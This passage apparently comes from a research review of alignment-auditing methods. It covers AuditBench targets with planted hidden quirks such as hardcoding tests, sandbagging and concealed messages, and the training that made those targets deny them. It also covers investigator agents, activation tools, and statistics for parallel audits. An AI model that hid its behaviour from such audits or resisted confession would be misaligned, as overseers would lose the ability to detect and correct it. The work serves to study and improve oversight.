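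Auditors need explanations that mention the hidden objective, and the frequency of these increased less smoothly. The researchers gave the target nine prompts, some general ("What is your hidden goal?") and some designed to bring out a quirk, such as a request for an omelette recipe. They counted how often the NLA's explanations used terms related to reward-model bias. These terms generally became more frequent over training, and some explanations named the Oxford study, but the researchers do not understand why mentions spiked about halfway through. They suggest the spike may be noise from counting matching words, or that an NLA's recall of a single concept doesn't improve steadily.

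With only nine prompts, noise is a plausible explanation. Even a reliable count of mentions would measure the tool's output, not how often the agent succeeds. An agent needs only one clear mention in a place where it looks, so doubling the number of mentions might not help a run that already has one. To measure how auditing success changes with the amount of NLA training, experimenters would have to save NLAs from several points in training and run many agents with each.

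FVE is also a poor measure for comparing tools across target models. Of the NLAs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the one for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE throughout training but did best on four of five tests of whether the explanations contained information known to be available. All three NLAs improved on the five tests with training, though some gains were small. For example, the Opus 4.6 NLA rose only from 83% to 86% on a classification test.

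Bazzani and Mossing tracked more abilities over a longer stretch of training and found that they diverged. They trained 12 NLAs for Qwen3-8B, using four training recipes with three runs each, and tested them repeatedly over 500 iterations. Scores on every evaluation improved dramatically in the first 100. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at revealing secret words and at naming concepts that researchers had injected into the activations. They stopped improving at guessing a blogger's age and at telling whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They got worse at describing how the model had solved a math problem and at identifying the period a book was written in, even though reconstruction kept improving.

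Bazzani and Mossing suggest three reasons training might stop helping. The activations may not contain the information. They may contain it, but in a form that contributes little to reconstruction, so the verbalizer gradually replaces it with something that contributes more. Or the verbalizer may need more training. An auditor would benefit from training the same NLA further only in the last case. An auditor who doesn't know what the flaw is can't tell in advance which case applies, and the FVE doesn't distinguish them, since it rises in all three.

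When Bazzani and Mossing penalized false claims throughout training, the explanations contained fewer false claims but became vague. For a text about a Korean language program, an ordinary NLA's explanation named two universities, while the penalized NLA's explanation mentioned only a "likely university setting". Training normally first and rewarding accuracy only in the last 50 iterations worked better, making the claims more accurate with little loss elsewhere.

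A tool that needs no training can outperform one that does. In tests on models fine-tuned to misbehave, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that NLAs scored well above an agent with only black-box access. But the highest average score went to a simpler, training-free method that compares the model's activations before and after fine-tuning.

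## Comparing tools across many planted quirks

A tool that works on the reward-model target may not work on others. AuditBench lets researchers test the same tool against many quirks planted in different ways. With chat alone, its agent finds the quirk in 35.5% of runs. With one more tool, the rate ranges from 22.3% to 58.0%, and the effect depends heavily on the target's training.

### How the targets differ

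All 56 targets are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that answer as PRISM-4, an assistant from a fictional company. Each has one of 14 quirks. Some quirks, such as flattering the user or trying to build an emotional bond, appear in almost any conversation. Others appear only in particular situations. For example, targets with one quirk subtly favor Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and targets with another hide messages about AI welfare in their output when the task appears to be generating synthetic data.

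Sheshadri and colleagues planted every quirk in two ways. One was to fine-tune Llama on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displays the quirk, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations. The other was to train it on 40,000 documents describing fictional evaluations in which researchers observed the quirk in PRISM-4. The reward-model target also learned from such documents.

Sheshadri and colleagues report that document-trained models initially admitted the quirk on about 51% of test prompts and transcript-trained models on about 9%. To reduce this, the researchers used an automated red-teamer to extract confessions, had a language model rewrite them to remove anything revealing, and trained the target models on the results. They tried two training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses only the rewritten replies, while Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) also uses the original confessions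 as examples of what to avoid. KTO worked better, reducing the confession rate to about 2% for document-trained models and 1% for transcript-trained models.

Fourteen quirks, two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession give 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 targets.

### Thirteen tool configurations

The investigator agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the target and set its system prompt, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it gets one more tool. With 16 runs for each target and configuration, the comparison takes 11,648 audits.

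Four of the added tools are black-box. Prefilling works as it did in the human game. With user sampling, the target writes the next *user* message instead of a reply. With text completion, it continues raw text without a chat format. The fourth tool gives the agent transcripts from Petri, an open-source auditing program from Anthropic that had already run several hundred conversations with the target. The agent can read summaries of the 50 most suspicious conversations and open any of them in full.

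Five tools are white-box. The agent can read SAE features, or use the logit lens, which translates activations from a middle layer into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. It can also use an activation oracle, a language model that describes another model's activations in words. The other two steer the target, one with the difference between the activations for an honest and a dishonest response, and the other with a vector derived from prefills that tend to draw out confessions.

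The last three tools are scaffolded versions of prefilling, user sampling and text completion. The agent gives a hint about what to explore, and a second copy of Claude Haiku 4.5 writes 20 or 100 varied inputs. The tool runs the target on all of them and returns the results together.

### What each tool added

The current figures come from a second round of experiments. Sheshadri and colleagues checked 11,060 transcripts from the first round and found that in 20.3% of them, almost all from KTO targets, the target continued past the end of its reply and invented an answer from the user. The cause was a bug in the training data, where 11.2% of the KTO pairs had a user's message as the text the target was supposed to learn from. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected targets and reran every experiment.

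| Tool added to chat | Success rate | Change from chat alone (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% | +22.5 |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% | +17.7 |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% | +16.1 |
| None | 35.5% | – |
| The same three tools, unscaffolded | 34.5–35.0% | −1.0 to −0.5 |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% | −4.6 |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% | −13.2 |

The three sampling tools helped the agent only when another model wrote the inputs. Part of the gain may come from extra computation that the experiment doesn't count, since tool outputs are excluded from the agent's limit of 25,000 tokens. One large call to a scaffolded tool can return 100 replies from the target of up to 128 tokens each, or up to 12,800 tokens in total. An agent using the unscaffolded tool would have to write 100 inputs itself to get as much. The comparison therefore holds the agent's own writing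 fixed and lets the total computation vary. It shows that scaffolding is a good way to use an agent's limited tokens, but not that it finds more per dollar.

### Success by training method

The scaffolded tools' gains come mostly from the document-trained targets. With scaffolded text completion, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained targets with SFT and 82.6% on those with KTO. Each of the four training combinations has 14 targets, so the overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of about 31% on the transcript-trained targets. Scaffolded text completion, the best tool overall, probably gave little or no help on those targets.

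This is probably because the document-trained targets learned from thousands of reports about PRISM-4's quirk. When the agent supplies the opening of a memo or an article, the target can continue it as it would one of those reports. The training against confession used conversations and apparently did little to prevent this. A transcript-trained target has no such reports to reproduce.

The hardest targets combine transcripts with KTO. On these, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over chat alone. That is about five extra successes in 224 runs, which could easily be chance, especially since it is the largest gain among 12 tools.

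The differences between training methods are much smaller with chat alone. The agent succeeded in 40.2% of runs on document-trained targets with SFT, and the overall average of 35.5% implies about 34% across the other three groups. The training method therefore mainly affects whether additional tools help.

A developer choosing a tool needs to know which group a real flaw would resemble. Accidental flaws rarely come with documents describing them, so the transcript-trained targets seem the closer match. If so, 58.0% is too high an estimate for real flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues, however, say they don't know which combination best matches future models, and they recommend testing tools on many kinds of target.

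The white-box tools did worse than one might expect, even though the researchers had trained the targets to withstand questioning and not inspection of their activations. On document-trained targets with SFT, the five white-box tools averaged 46.9%, against 40.2% for chat alone. On transcript-trained targets, they averaged 34.4%, against 33.5% for chat alone. Activation oracles and steering with the prefill vector were the best of the five, while the logit lens and SAE helped little with any type of target.

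### Two quirks that chat alone rarely finds

Averages across quirks can hide that a tool is very useful for a few of them. For example, one quirk is skepticism toward AI regulation that appears only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. On one target with this quirk, the agent succeeded once in 16 runs with chat alone and eight times with an SAE.

The SAE was a published one for ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, and its training data was unrelated to PRISM-4. The researchers ran the target on 50 general questions about its goals and secrets, recorded the most active features, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 remove those related only to punctuation, grammar or typical chatbot behavior. The remaining list included features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. Prompted by these features, the agent asked about AI policy until it found that the target was unusually critical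 of regulation when the subject was AI.

A generic SAE could help here, unlike in the reward-model game, because the agent needed only a topic to ask about. Once the agent asked about AI legislation, the target showed the quirk openly.

The result is weaker evidence for SAEs in general. Testing 12 added tools on 56 targets gives 672 comparisons with chat alone, and a few gaps as large as 1 against 8 would arise by chance. The agent's transcript is better evidence, since it shows the agent moving from the features to the right questions. But the researchers had tuned the SAE's filters on models with this quirk. They developed their tools on 12 of the 56 targets, which covered six quirks, including opposition to AI regulation.

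The agent can find the same quirk with other tools. In the first round of experiments, the SAE raised the agent's wins from 0 to 3 in 16 runs, while activation oracles led to 14 wins and scaffolded user sampling to 16.

User sampling was most useful for contextual optimism, a quirk that makes the target give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treat everyone else normally. An agent that never mentions Anthropic will see nothing unusual, and in the first round none of the white-box tools helped. With scaffolded user sampling, the target wrote messages from users who introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers. The agent then posed as researchers from different AI companies and compared the replies. In that round, it found the quirk in 16 of 16 runs on a transcript-trained target and 15 of 16 on a document-trained one.

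Sheshadri and colleagues explain that the target reveals its training distribution when it has to write as the user. This is somewhat surprising for the transcript-trained target, because the researchers trained it to predict only the assistant's messages. It presumably learned what kind of user it was talking to from the replies it had to produce. Training against confession taught it what to avoid when writing as the assistant, but didn't cover messages written as the user.

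### Why useful evidence may not raise the success rate

Running the agent thousands of times is expensive, so the researchers first tested each tool without the agent. In one test, they put all of a tool's output into a single prompt and had Claude Haiku 4.5 guess ten possible quirks. In another, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 what the quirk was and asked whether each piece of output would help an auditor who didn't know the quirk. The second test is easier to pass because a model that already knows the quirk can more easily recognize clues to it.

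Some tools did well on these tests but did not raise the agent's success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three causes.

Agents may not use a good tool enough. They typically called user sampling only 5 to 10 times before returning to ordinary questions, even when the researchers told them to use it frequently. They also used prefilling badly, often starting the reply with words the target would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding addresses both problems by producing many varied inputs from one call. It changes both the number and quality of the inputs, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed to the improvement.

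The agent may leave tools unused partly because of its instructions. An earlier version asked it to try all its tools, while the revised version tells it not to spend turns on a tool "just because it exists". The change could reduce distraction, but it could also discourage the agent from persisting with an unfamiliar tool that needs many attempts. Running the same tools with both sets of instructions would show which effect is larger.

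The second cause is distraction. An agent with Petri transcripts can still do everything the chat-only agent can, so its lower success rate must come from how it spends its effort. Sheshadri and colleagues found that these agents relied too much on the transcripts and explored less. The transcripts' effect differed greatly between quirks. The animal-welfare quirk makes a target withhold information that could help users harm animals, and the agent found it in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone but in 37 with Petri transcripts. For targets that defer to users who are wrong, the transcripts raised the count from 17 to 41.

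Those two changes nearly cancel out. Across all 896 runs, the agent had about 41 fewer wins with the transcripts than without them, so the losses came almost entirely from the other 12 quirks. Petri's default scenarios partly explain these losses, because they mostly give the target opportunities for serious sabotage and few AuditBench quirks involve sabotage. Agents with and without the transcripts also find different quirks, which matters when a developer can run both.

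Honesty steering distracts the agent in a different way. Steered targets often admit to misalignment they don't have, and the agent then investigates the false confession. An agent with an SAE can ignore the feature list, but the steering tool replaces ordinary chat and returns both a normal and a steered reply to every message, so the agent has to read the misleading replies throughout the audit.

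The third cause is that an agent may see good evidence and fail to form the right hypothesis. For example, one target hardcodes test cases, a quirk the July 2025 agent also missed. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a strong clue to anyone who already knows the quirk. The agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding, but never set a programming task that would have exposed the cheating.

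These causes need different remedies. If agents don't use a tool, a developer can fix this by running it automatically. If the tool distracts them, the developer can filter its output or remove the tool. These changes don't help an agent that reads the right clue but can't think what to test, although a more capable model might do better.

### Better versions of existing tools

Steering can work well even when one steering vector performs poorly. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), published after AuditBench's first round, reports a test of a rebuilt honesty tool on the document-trained targets. The agent found the quirk in about 83–91% of runs, compared with 35–39% for AuditBench's original honesty tool and 42–44% without steering. The researchers had changed both how they applied the vector and the examples they used to compute it.

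The comparison rates come from AuditBench's first round, so they may not match the corrected targets exactly. But an improvement of more than 40 points is far too large for the revision to explain easily. Honesty steering came last in AuditBench's ranking, yet a better version does about as well as scaffolded text completion on the same kinds of target, so the ranking compares particular implementations of tools. The rebuilt version succeeded on document-trained targets, but that doesn't show whether it would help with transcript-trained ones.

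### Teaching targets to describe themselves

Researchers build an introspection adapter by planting known behaviors in many copies of a base model, then training a single adapter that makes each copy describe its own behavior when asked. They trained the adapter used with AuditBench on a pool of almost 600 such models, none of them from AuditBench. In a second stage of training, they rewarded accurate descriptions over invented ones.

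*Introspection Adapters* reports that the AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of runs with the adapter, 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best white-box tool. The last two figures predate AuditBench's revision. In the revised results, scaffolded text completion reaches 58.0%, which would reduce the adapter's lead from six points to one. This comparison still mixes two rounds of experiments, so a fair ranking would require running the adapter on the corrected targets.

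The adapter itself produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 targets. An agent can still fail on one of these 50, because the correct description may be mixed in with many wrong ones. Adapters often produce false descriptions that resemble behaviors in their training data. For AuditBench targets that do not deliberately underperform, 15.8% of the answers claimed that they did. An agent with an adapter therefore has to test the target's self-descriptions, as it would a steered confession.

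Using the smaller Qwen3-14B, the researchers also trained adapters on between one and seven categories of behavior. On new models from the training categories, the share of correct descriptions rose from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench models, it rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then stopped improving, even as results on the training categories continued to improve.

Audits of ordinary models pose a further problem, because an adapter learns to report what fine-tuning has added to a base model, and a flaw may already be in the base. To test this, the researchers trained adapters on two AuditBench models as if they were ordinary base models. These adapters described the planted quirk in 8% and 10% of answers, which is still useful but well below the 22% and 26% achieved when the quirk was added after the adapter's training.

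### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Model diffing compares a model's behavior or activations before and after fine-tuning. It can narrow an auditor's search because anything fine-tuning added must be part of the difference. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work in which an agent with such a tool inferred the subject of a model's fine-tuning much better than agents that could only ask questions.

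On AuditBench itself, they used diffing more narrowly, to look for side effects of training. After fixing the KTO bug, they compared three retrained targets with the original Llama. The invented user messages were gone, but the targets sometimes made up facts, such as PRISM-4's number of parameters, or wandered off topic. The researchers already knew the planted quirks, so this was a quality check rather than an audit. Still, it shows that a diff picks up incidental damage from fine-tuning along with the quirk. An agent would have to tell the two apart, which is the same difficulty it has with noisy tools.

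### Amplifying a bias before the audit

Another way to use the earlier version is to exaggerate the difference until an auditor can see it. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) tested this with AuditBench's agent, but on their own small models instead of the 56 targets. They gave one copy of Llama 3.2 3B a hidden preference for owls and another a hidden preference for the soft drink Fanta. The models expressed these preferences when asked about favorite animals or sodas, but almost never otherwise.

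The auditor starts from the unmodified base model and attaches a cartridge, a short block of trainable numbers that acts somewhat like a hidden prompt. It trains the cartridge to make the base model imitate the suspected one on 5,000 unrelated prompts. Training minimizes

L = average over prompts of KL(P ‖ Q),

where P is the suspected model's probability distribution over the next token, Q is that of the base model with the cartridge, and KL measures how far Q is from P. The cartridge is too small to copy every difference. It tends to learn the strongest consistent one, the preference, and to lose the weaker adjustments that kept it hidden. The auditor then examines the base model with the cartridge attached.

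Talaei and colleagues ran 30 audits of each model before and after amplification. For owls, the AuditBench agent's success rate rose from 13% to 30% (4 successful audits to 9). Chance alone would produce a gap that large about a fifth of the time. For Fanta, the rate rose from 17% to 67% (5 to 20), which chance cannot plausibly explain. A version of Petri adapted to look for preferences improved more clearly in both cases, from 37% to 70% for owls and from 33% to 100% for Fanta.

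In tests of cartridges with 4 to 64 tokens, amplification peaked at 16 tokens and then declined, because a larger cartridge can also learn to hide the preference. Standard fine-tuning methods with far more trainable parameters had the same problem. Copies of the Fanta model made with these methods named Fanta in 70% or more of their answers about favorite sodas, yet the AuditBench agent identified the preference in only 20% and 40% of audits.

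The experiment suits the method unusually well. The researchers planted each preference by training a model to behave as if it had been given a one-sentence prompt, such as an instruction to always name Fanta as its favorite soda. A cartridge takes the same form inside the model as a prompt, so it can easily reproduce such an instruction. The researchers expect amplification to be weaker for flaws spread across many unrelated changes. Amplification also requires access to the original base model and the suspected model's output probabilities.

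### What AuditBench leaves open

Each target is a narrow fine-tune, an existing model that the researchers trained to show one specific behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues note that this kind of training changes a small and easily interpreted part of a model's activations. A flaw that develops gradually during ordinary training may be more diffuse, in which case tools that detect narrow changes could do worse on it than they do here.

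Almost all the results come from Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers also released versions based on Qwen3 14B, but a separate check suggests that some of these display their quirks only weakly. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a preregistered test of 13 AuditBench models against ordinary Qwen3-14B. Only seven met both criteria, which were to show the quirk on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and to clearly exceed the ordinary model's rate. The Llama targets all show their quirks more often than ordinary Llama, but that is a less demanding standard. Experimenters should check how often a target displays its quirk before attributing a missed quirk to the auditor.

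Llama also had odd behaviors before anyone planted a quirk, and the researchers did not remove them. An agent may accurately report one of these real problems and still be scored as failing, because only the planted quirk counts as a correct answer.

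## Running more auditors in parallel

In the reward-model game, Anthropic's agent succeeded 13% of the time when it worked alone. But a developer can run ten copies at once and needs only one to find the answer. Coverage is the chance that at least one of several runs finds the quirk. It is an upper limit on how often the developer learns the quirk, because somebody still has to recognize the right report. Anthropic's 42% success rate for combined runs includes that step.

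Suppose each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One run fails with probability 1 − p and all k runs fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 13%, this gives:

| Runs (k) | Chance that all fail | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 13% |
| 2 | 76% | 24% |
| 4 | 57% | 43% |
| 10 | 25% | 75% |
| 20 | 6% | 94% |

Returns diminish steadily, with the tenth run adding 3.7 percentage points and the twentieth adding 0.9. Because the runs happen in parallel, ten take about as long as one but cost ten times as much.

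The result is sensitive to p, the success rate of a single run. Thirteen wins in 100 runs are consistent with a p between 7% and 21%, and over that range the chance that at least one of ten runs succeeds rises from 52% to 91%.

### Targets of unequal difficulty

A developer who audits a new model doesn't know p for that model and may be tempted to use the average from earlier targets. This overstates coverage. Take four targets on which a single run succeeds with probability 0, 1/16, 8/16 and 15/16:

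| Target | 1 run | 4 runs | 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| p = 1/16 | 6% | 23% | 64% |
| p = 8/16 | 50% | 94% | Nearly 100% |
| p = 15/16 | 94% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Average coverage | 38% | 54% | 66% |
| Formula applied to the average p | 38% | 85% | Nearly 100% |

Average coverage can never exceed 75%, because the auditors never find the quirk in the first target, no matter how many are run. Getting within one percentage point of that limit takes 50 runs on each target. After the first few runs, almost all the improvement comes from the second target.

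AuditBench's targets differ by about this much. Sheshadri and colleagues report in their blog post on the benchmark that some targets show their quirk in nearly every response, while ordinary prompting often fails to bring out other targets' quirks at all.

The benchmark's average success rate is therefore a poor guide to coverage. With chat alone, the agent succeeds in 35.5% of runs. Four runs per target would cover 83% of targets if all were equally hard, but only 35.5% if the agent always succeeded on some targets and never on the rest.

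Counts for individual targets narrow this down. If an experimenter has recorded n runs on a target, c of them successful, the standard estimate of coverage for any k up to n is

coverage = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The estimate is simply the share of all possible groups of k recorded runs that contain at least one success. For the document-trained target that is skeptical of AI regulation, the 16 runs that Sheshadri and colleagues made with each tool give:

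| Tool | Wins in 16 runs | 1 run | 4 runs | 8 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat alone | 1 | 6% | 25% | 50% |
| SAE | 8 | 50% | 96% | Nearly 100% |
| Activation oracles | 14 | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 15 | 94% | 100% | 100% |

If the true success rate with chat alone is 1/16 for this target, a developer needs 11 chat-only runs to match one run with the SAE, and 43 to match one run with scaffolded text completion. These numbers are very uncertain because one success in 16 runs is compatible with true rates from 0.2% to 30%. Matching one SAE run could take anywhere from two chat-only runs to several hundred.

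Pooled counts are less useful for estimating the benefit of parallel runs, because they don't show how successes are distributed across targets. The agent found the quirk of deferring to mistaken users in 17 of 64 chat-only runs, spread over four targets. If the successes were spread as evenly as possible, the chance that at least one of four runs on a target finds the quirk would average about 75%. If 16 of the 17 successes came from one target, it would average about 31%.

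### Shared hunches and shared evidence

Copies of an agent have the same habits, but this alone doesn't invalidate the formula as long as each copy makes its random choices separately. If most copies start with the same wrong guess about a target, p is low for that target, and if no copy ever sets a programming task that would expose hardcoded tests, p is zero. The formula then correctly predicts that adding copies will help little. Using a p measured on easier targets would make the predicted success rate too high.

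Anthropic ran agents in parallel partly because a single agent tends to fixate on its early hypotheses. Parallel runs help when the agents start with different hypotheses, since one agent's fixation doesn't affect the others.

Copies of an auditor are not independent when they rely on the same evidence, generated only once. With AuditBench's Petri tool, for example, all 16 agents that audited a target could read the same 50 summaries. Half of the runs that read the summaries used their questions to test ideas taken from Petri, such as whether the target had a goal of self-preservation. Chat-only runs almost never raised that idea. A misleading set of transcripts can therefore mislead many auditors in the same way. A developer could avoid this by generating new transcripts for each run.

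*UpSkill*, a 2026 paper on training models to give more varied answers, offers a rough correction for correlated attempts. *UpSkill* (2026) replaces k with an effective number of attempts,

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the successes of two attempts. With ρ = 0.2, ten runs count as 3.6, and at p = 13% their coverage falls from 75% to 39%.

The correction can be too pessimistic. In the example with four targets, ρ is about 0.61, so 16 runs would count as only 1.6 independent runs and cover 52%, while the true figure is 66%. ρ alone doesn't distinguish targets that auditors would eventually solve with more runs from targets they would never solve.

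### What repeated sampling shows elsewhere

Researchers have studied the same problem in mathematics and programming, where attempts are easy to repeat. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had models attempt problems up to 10,000 times each and measured the share solved at least once. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, an open model from DeepSeek solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The issues must have differed in difficulty for the model, because 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them if they had been equally hard.

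In the same study, models from the Pythia family solved none of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts each. Brown and colleagues suggest that the models' training data contained too little code. Running more auditors in parallel may similarly fail to help if the auditor lacks the knowledge to recognize a quirk.

Running a cheap model several times can also be better value than running an expensive one once. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% at almost five times the price. However, alignment auditors have no equivalent of the software tests that can automatically pick out a working fix.

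Brown and colleagues found that coverage often rises along a smooth curve close to a power law. This is puzzling because the chance that all k attempts at a single problem fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks exponentially, much faster than a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed that failure rates fall exponentially on individual problems and attributed the slower fall in the average to the hardest problems.

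A simple case shows how this works. Suppose p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across targets. The average chance that all k runs fail is then

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᵏ dp = 1 / (k + 1).

Nine runs leave 10% of targets uncovered, and 99 runs leave 1%. Halving the uncovered share takes roughly twice as many runs, whereas on a single target with p = 1/2, one extra run would halve the chance of failure. The average improves slowly because the runs soon find the easy quirks, so the remaining failures come increasingly from targets with very small p.

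More generally, if the density of targets near p = 0 is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹, average failure falls in proportion to k⁻ᵇ. The smaller b is, the more very hard targets there are and the less each extra run helps. Schaeffer and colleagues also explain why success rose faster than a power law when other researchers repeatedly tried to make Llama 3 8B answer harmful requests. Those researchers could break the model's safeguards on every prompt within their budget, so no group of nearly impossible prompts slowed the average.

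Whether audits follow a power law depends on how many quirks are almost impossible to find, and AuditBench has too few runs per target to tell. If 16 runs on a target all fail, the chance that a single run succeeds could still be 0, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10, and these would lead to very different results in an audit with 100 runs.

Singh and Singh (2026) proved a general version of this limit in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*. If experimenters make n runs on each target and pool the counts, the data determine average coverage for up to n runs. For more than n runs, except in special cases, different assumptions about the spread of p fit the data equally well but give different forecasts. Adding targets makes the estimates for up to n runs more precise but doesn't remove this ambiguity.

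To see how large the ambiguity can be, they took problems that Brown and colleagues had attempted 10,000 times and calculated what one could learn from 16 attempts per problem. Given that information, the highest and lowest possible failure rates for 1,000 attempts differed by a factor of 1.5 in one of four cases and by a factor of more than 2,600 in another.

They also show that if a share z of targets yields no win in n runs, the share still uncovered after k runs lies between zᵏ⁄ⁿ and z. For example, if an agent finds nothing in 16 runs on 20% of targets, doubling to 32 runs would leave between 4% and 20% uncovered, ignoring sampling error. With 160 runs, the lower bound is practically zero, but the upper bound is still 20%. A developer who has done 16 runs per target therefore can't tell from the results whether 160 would be worthwhile.

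Forecasters narrow the range by assuming a shape for the distribution of p. According to Singh and Singh, *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) fits a beta distribution and makes extra attempts on the hard problems. When they tested forecasts that assume a beta distribution, using data with a fixed number of attempts, one forecast understated the remaining failures on a set of school math problems by a factor of at least 85. An auditor who made a similar error would be far too confident that no quirk remained.

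### Forecasting rare behaviors from many queries

A run may succeed or fail depending on whether the target ever shows its quirk, so it also helps to count queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, gave each query i its own probability pᵢ of producing an unwanted behavior. The chance of seeing the behavior at least once in n queries is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ),

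which is the coverage formula with a different p for each attempt. Much of the total often comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities.

To predict the highest probability in a much larger set of queries, the researchers converted each probability in a small test to a score, −log(−log pᵢ). They fitted a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the number of queries, then extended it to the larger set. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value.

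A 2026 study, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, also used risk estimates for individual queries to forecast the worst case among new queries. It tested the approach on 309 queries with 25 paraphrases each.

These methods require knowing which behavior to count, so an auditor who doesn't know the quirk can't use them. A team that has planted a quirk could use them to predict how many questions an auditor would need to ask before it appears. The forecasts also assume that new queries resemble the old ones, so a forecast based on queries that never mention Anthropic would miss the quirk of praising the company's researchers.

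### Many conversations instead of many investigations

Anthropic's breadth-first red-teaming agent of July 2025 started each conversation from a seed instruction describing one idea for provoking bad behavior. Boyer reports that Anthropic ran 255 seeds twice each, for 510 conversations, and kept the 60 most concerning. The agent could set the target's instructions, write the start of the target's replies, simulate tools for the target, and return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else.

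The agent found seven of the ten planted quirks. VentureBeat reports that it struggled with the same quirks as another Anthropic agent, which builds tests for a behavior that researchers name in advance. The test-building agent had difficulty with self-promotion, research sandbagging and hardcoding test cases.

A shortage of conversations is unlikely to explain these misses, because a quirk that appears in 1% of conversations has a 99.4% chance of appearing at least once in 510. Either the missed quirks were much rarer than that in these conversations, or they appeared but were lost in the selection.

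Hardcoding was probably rare. According to Boyer, the coding problems the agent gave the target were not very hard, so the target had little reason to cheat. More conversations with equally easy problems would not have helped.

Self-promotion was more likely lost when conversations were selected for review. AuditBench's self-promoting targets show the quirk in nearly every response, and an agent that can only chat with them reliably finds it. The July version may have been subtler, but a filter that keeps the 60 most concerning of 510 conversations is likely to discard mild boasting in favor of anything more alarming. A developer could choose some conversations for review at random, which would favor common quirks over alarming ones.

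The investigator agent missed hardcoding and sandbagging too, which suggests that more copies of either agent would not have been enough.

New seeds can reveal quirks that repeated runs of the same seeds would miss. Suppose a quirk appears only with two particular seeds, and then in 30% of attempts. Running each of those seeds twice gives a 76% chance of seeing the quirk at least once, and running each four times gives a 94% chance. If neither seed is in the set, repeating the others won't reveal the quirk.

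Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) started with 111 seed scenarios, which the company ran on 14 leading models, and *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70. More seeds should reach more quirks, but the ten-quirk test used a single set of 255, so it can't show how quickly coverage grows with the number of seeds.

### Making the auditors differ

A developer can also vary the auditors' tools. Suppose a run with tool A misses a target's quirk with probability a, and a run with tool B misses it with probability b. Two runs with A both miss it with probability a², two runs with B with probability b², and one run with each with probability ab. Since (a − b)² is never negative,

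ab ≤ (a² + b²) / 2.

On every target, a mixed pair of independent runs therefore does at least as well as the average of the two matched pairs. It may still do worse than the better matched pair, but a developer who doesn't know the quirk can't tell which pair that is.

In AuditBench, for example, Petri transcripts helped with deference to mistaken users but hurt on the animal-welfare quirk. If each quirk's four targets are equally hard, two chat-only runs would cover an average of 72.8% across these two quirks, two runs with transcripts would cover 84.6%, and one of each would cover 85.5%. The mixed pair does well on both quirks. However, the tools differ most on these two quirks, and transcripts mostly reduced success on the other 12.

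Giving every auditor all the tools may not produce the same variety, because agents neglect some of them. Sheshadri and colleagues found that in two-thirds of the runs that offered the unscaffolded text completion tool, the agent never called it. A developer who wants different approaches may have to assign them to different runs.

Different language models might also miss different things. The best evidence on this comes from programming, where Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, asked coding agents built on 23 models to write the same program in three programming languages. They tested the 48 versions that passed an initial check on a million inputs. At least two versions failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

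Variety still helped, as the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 when Ron and colleagues combined three versions by majority vote. Coverage should tolerate shared failures better than voting does, because it needs only one auditor to succeed, while the vote needs two of the three versions to be correct.

Another study of generated code, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), found that repeated samples from one model tend to fail on the same inputs. Different models shared fewer failures, but the correlation depended strongly on the pair, ranging from 0.80 to 2.40 on a scale where 0 means independence. Failures also became more alike on harder inputs, which is discouraging for audits because hard quirks are the ones that need extra runs.

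Choosing models whose answers differ in meaning may not make their failures less correlated. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared pairs of models and found almost the same correlation between failures whether their answers were close or far apart in meaning (0.141 and 0.139). A measure based on text compression, adjusted to reflect the order in which models arrange their text, was a better predictor. The correlation fell from 0.167 for the least different pairs on this measure to 0.086 for the most different.

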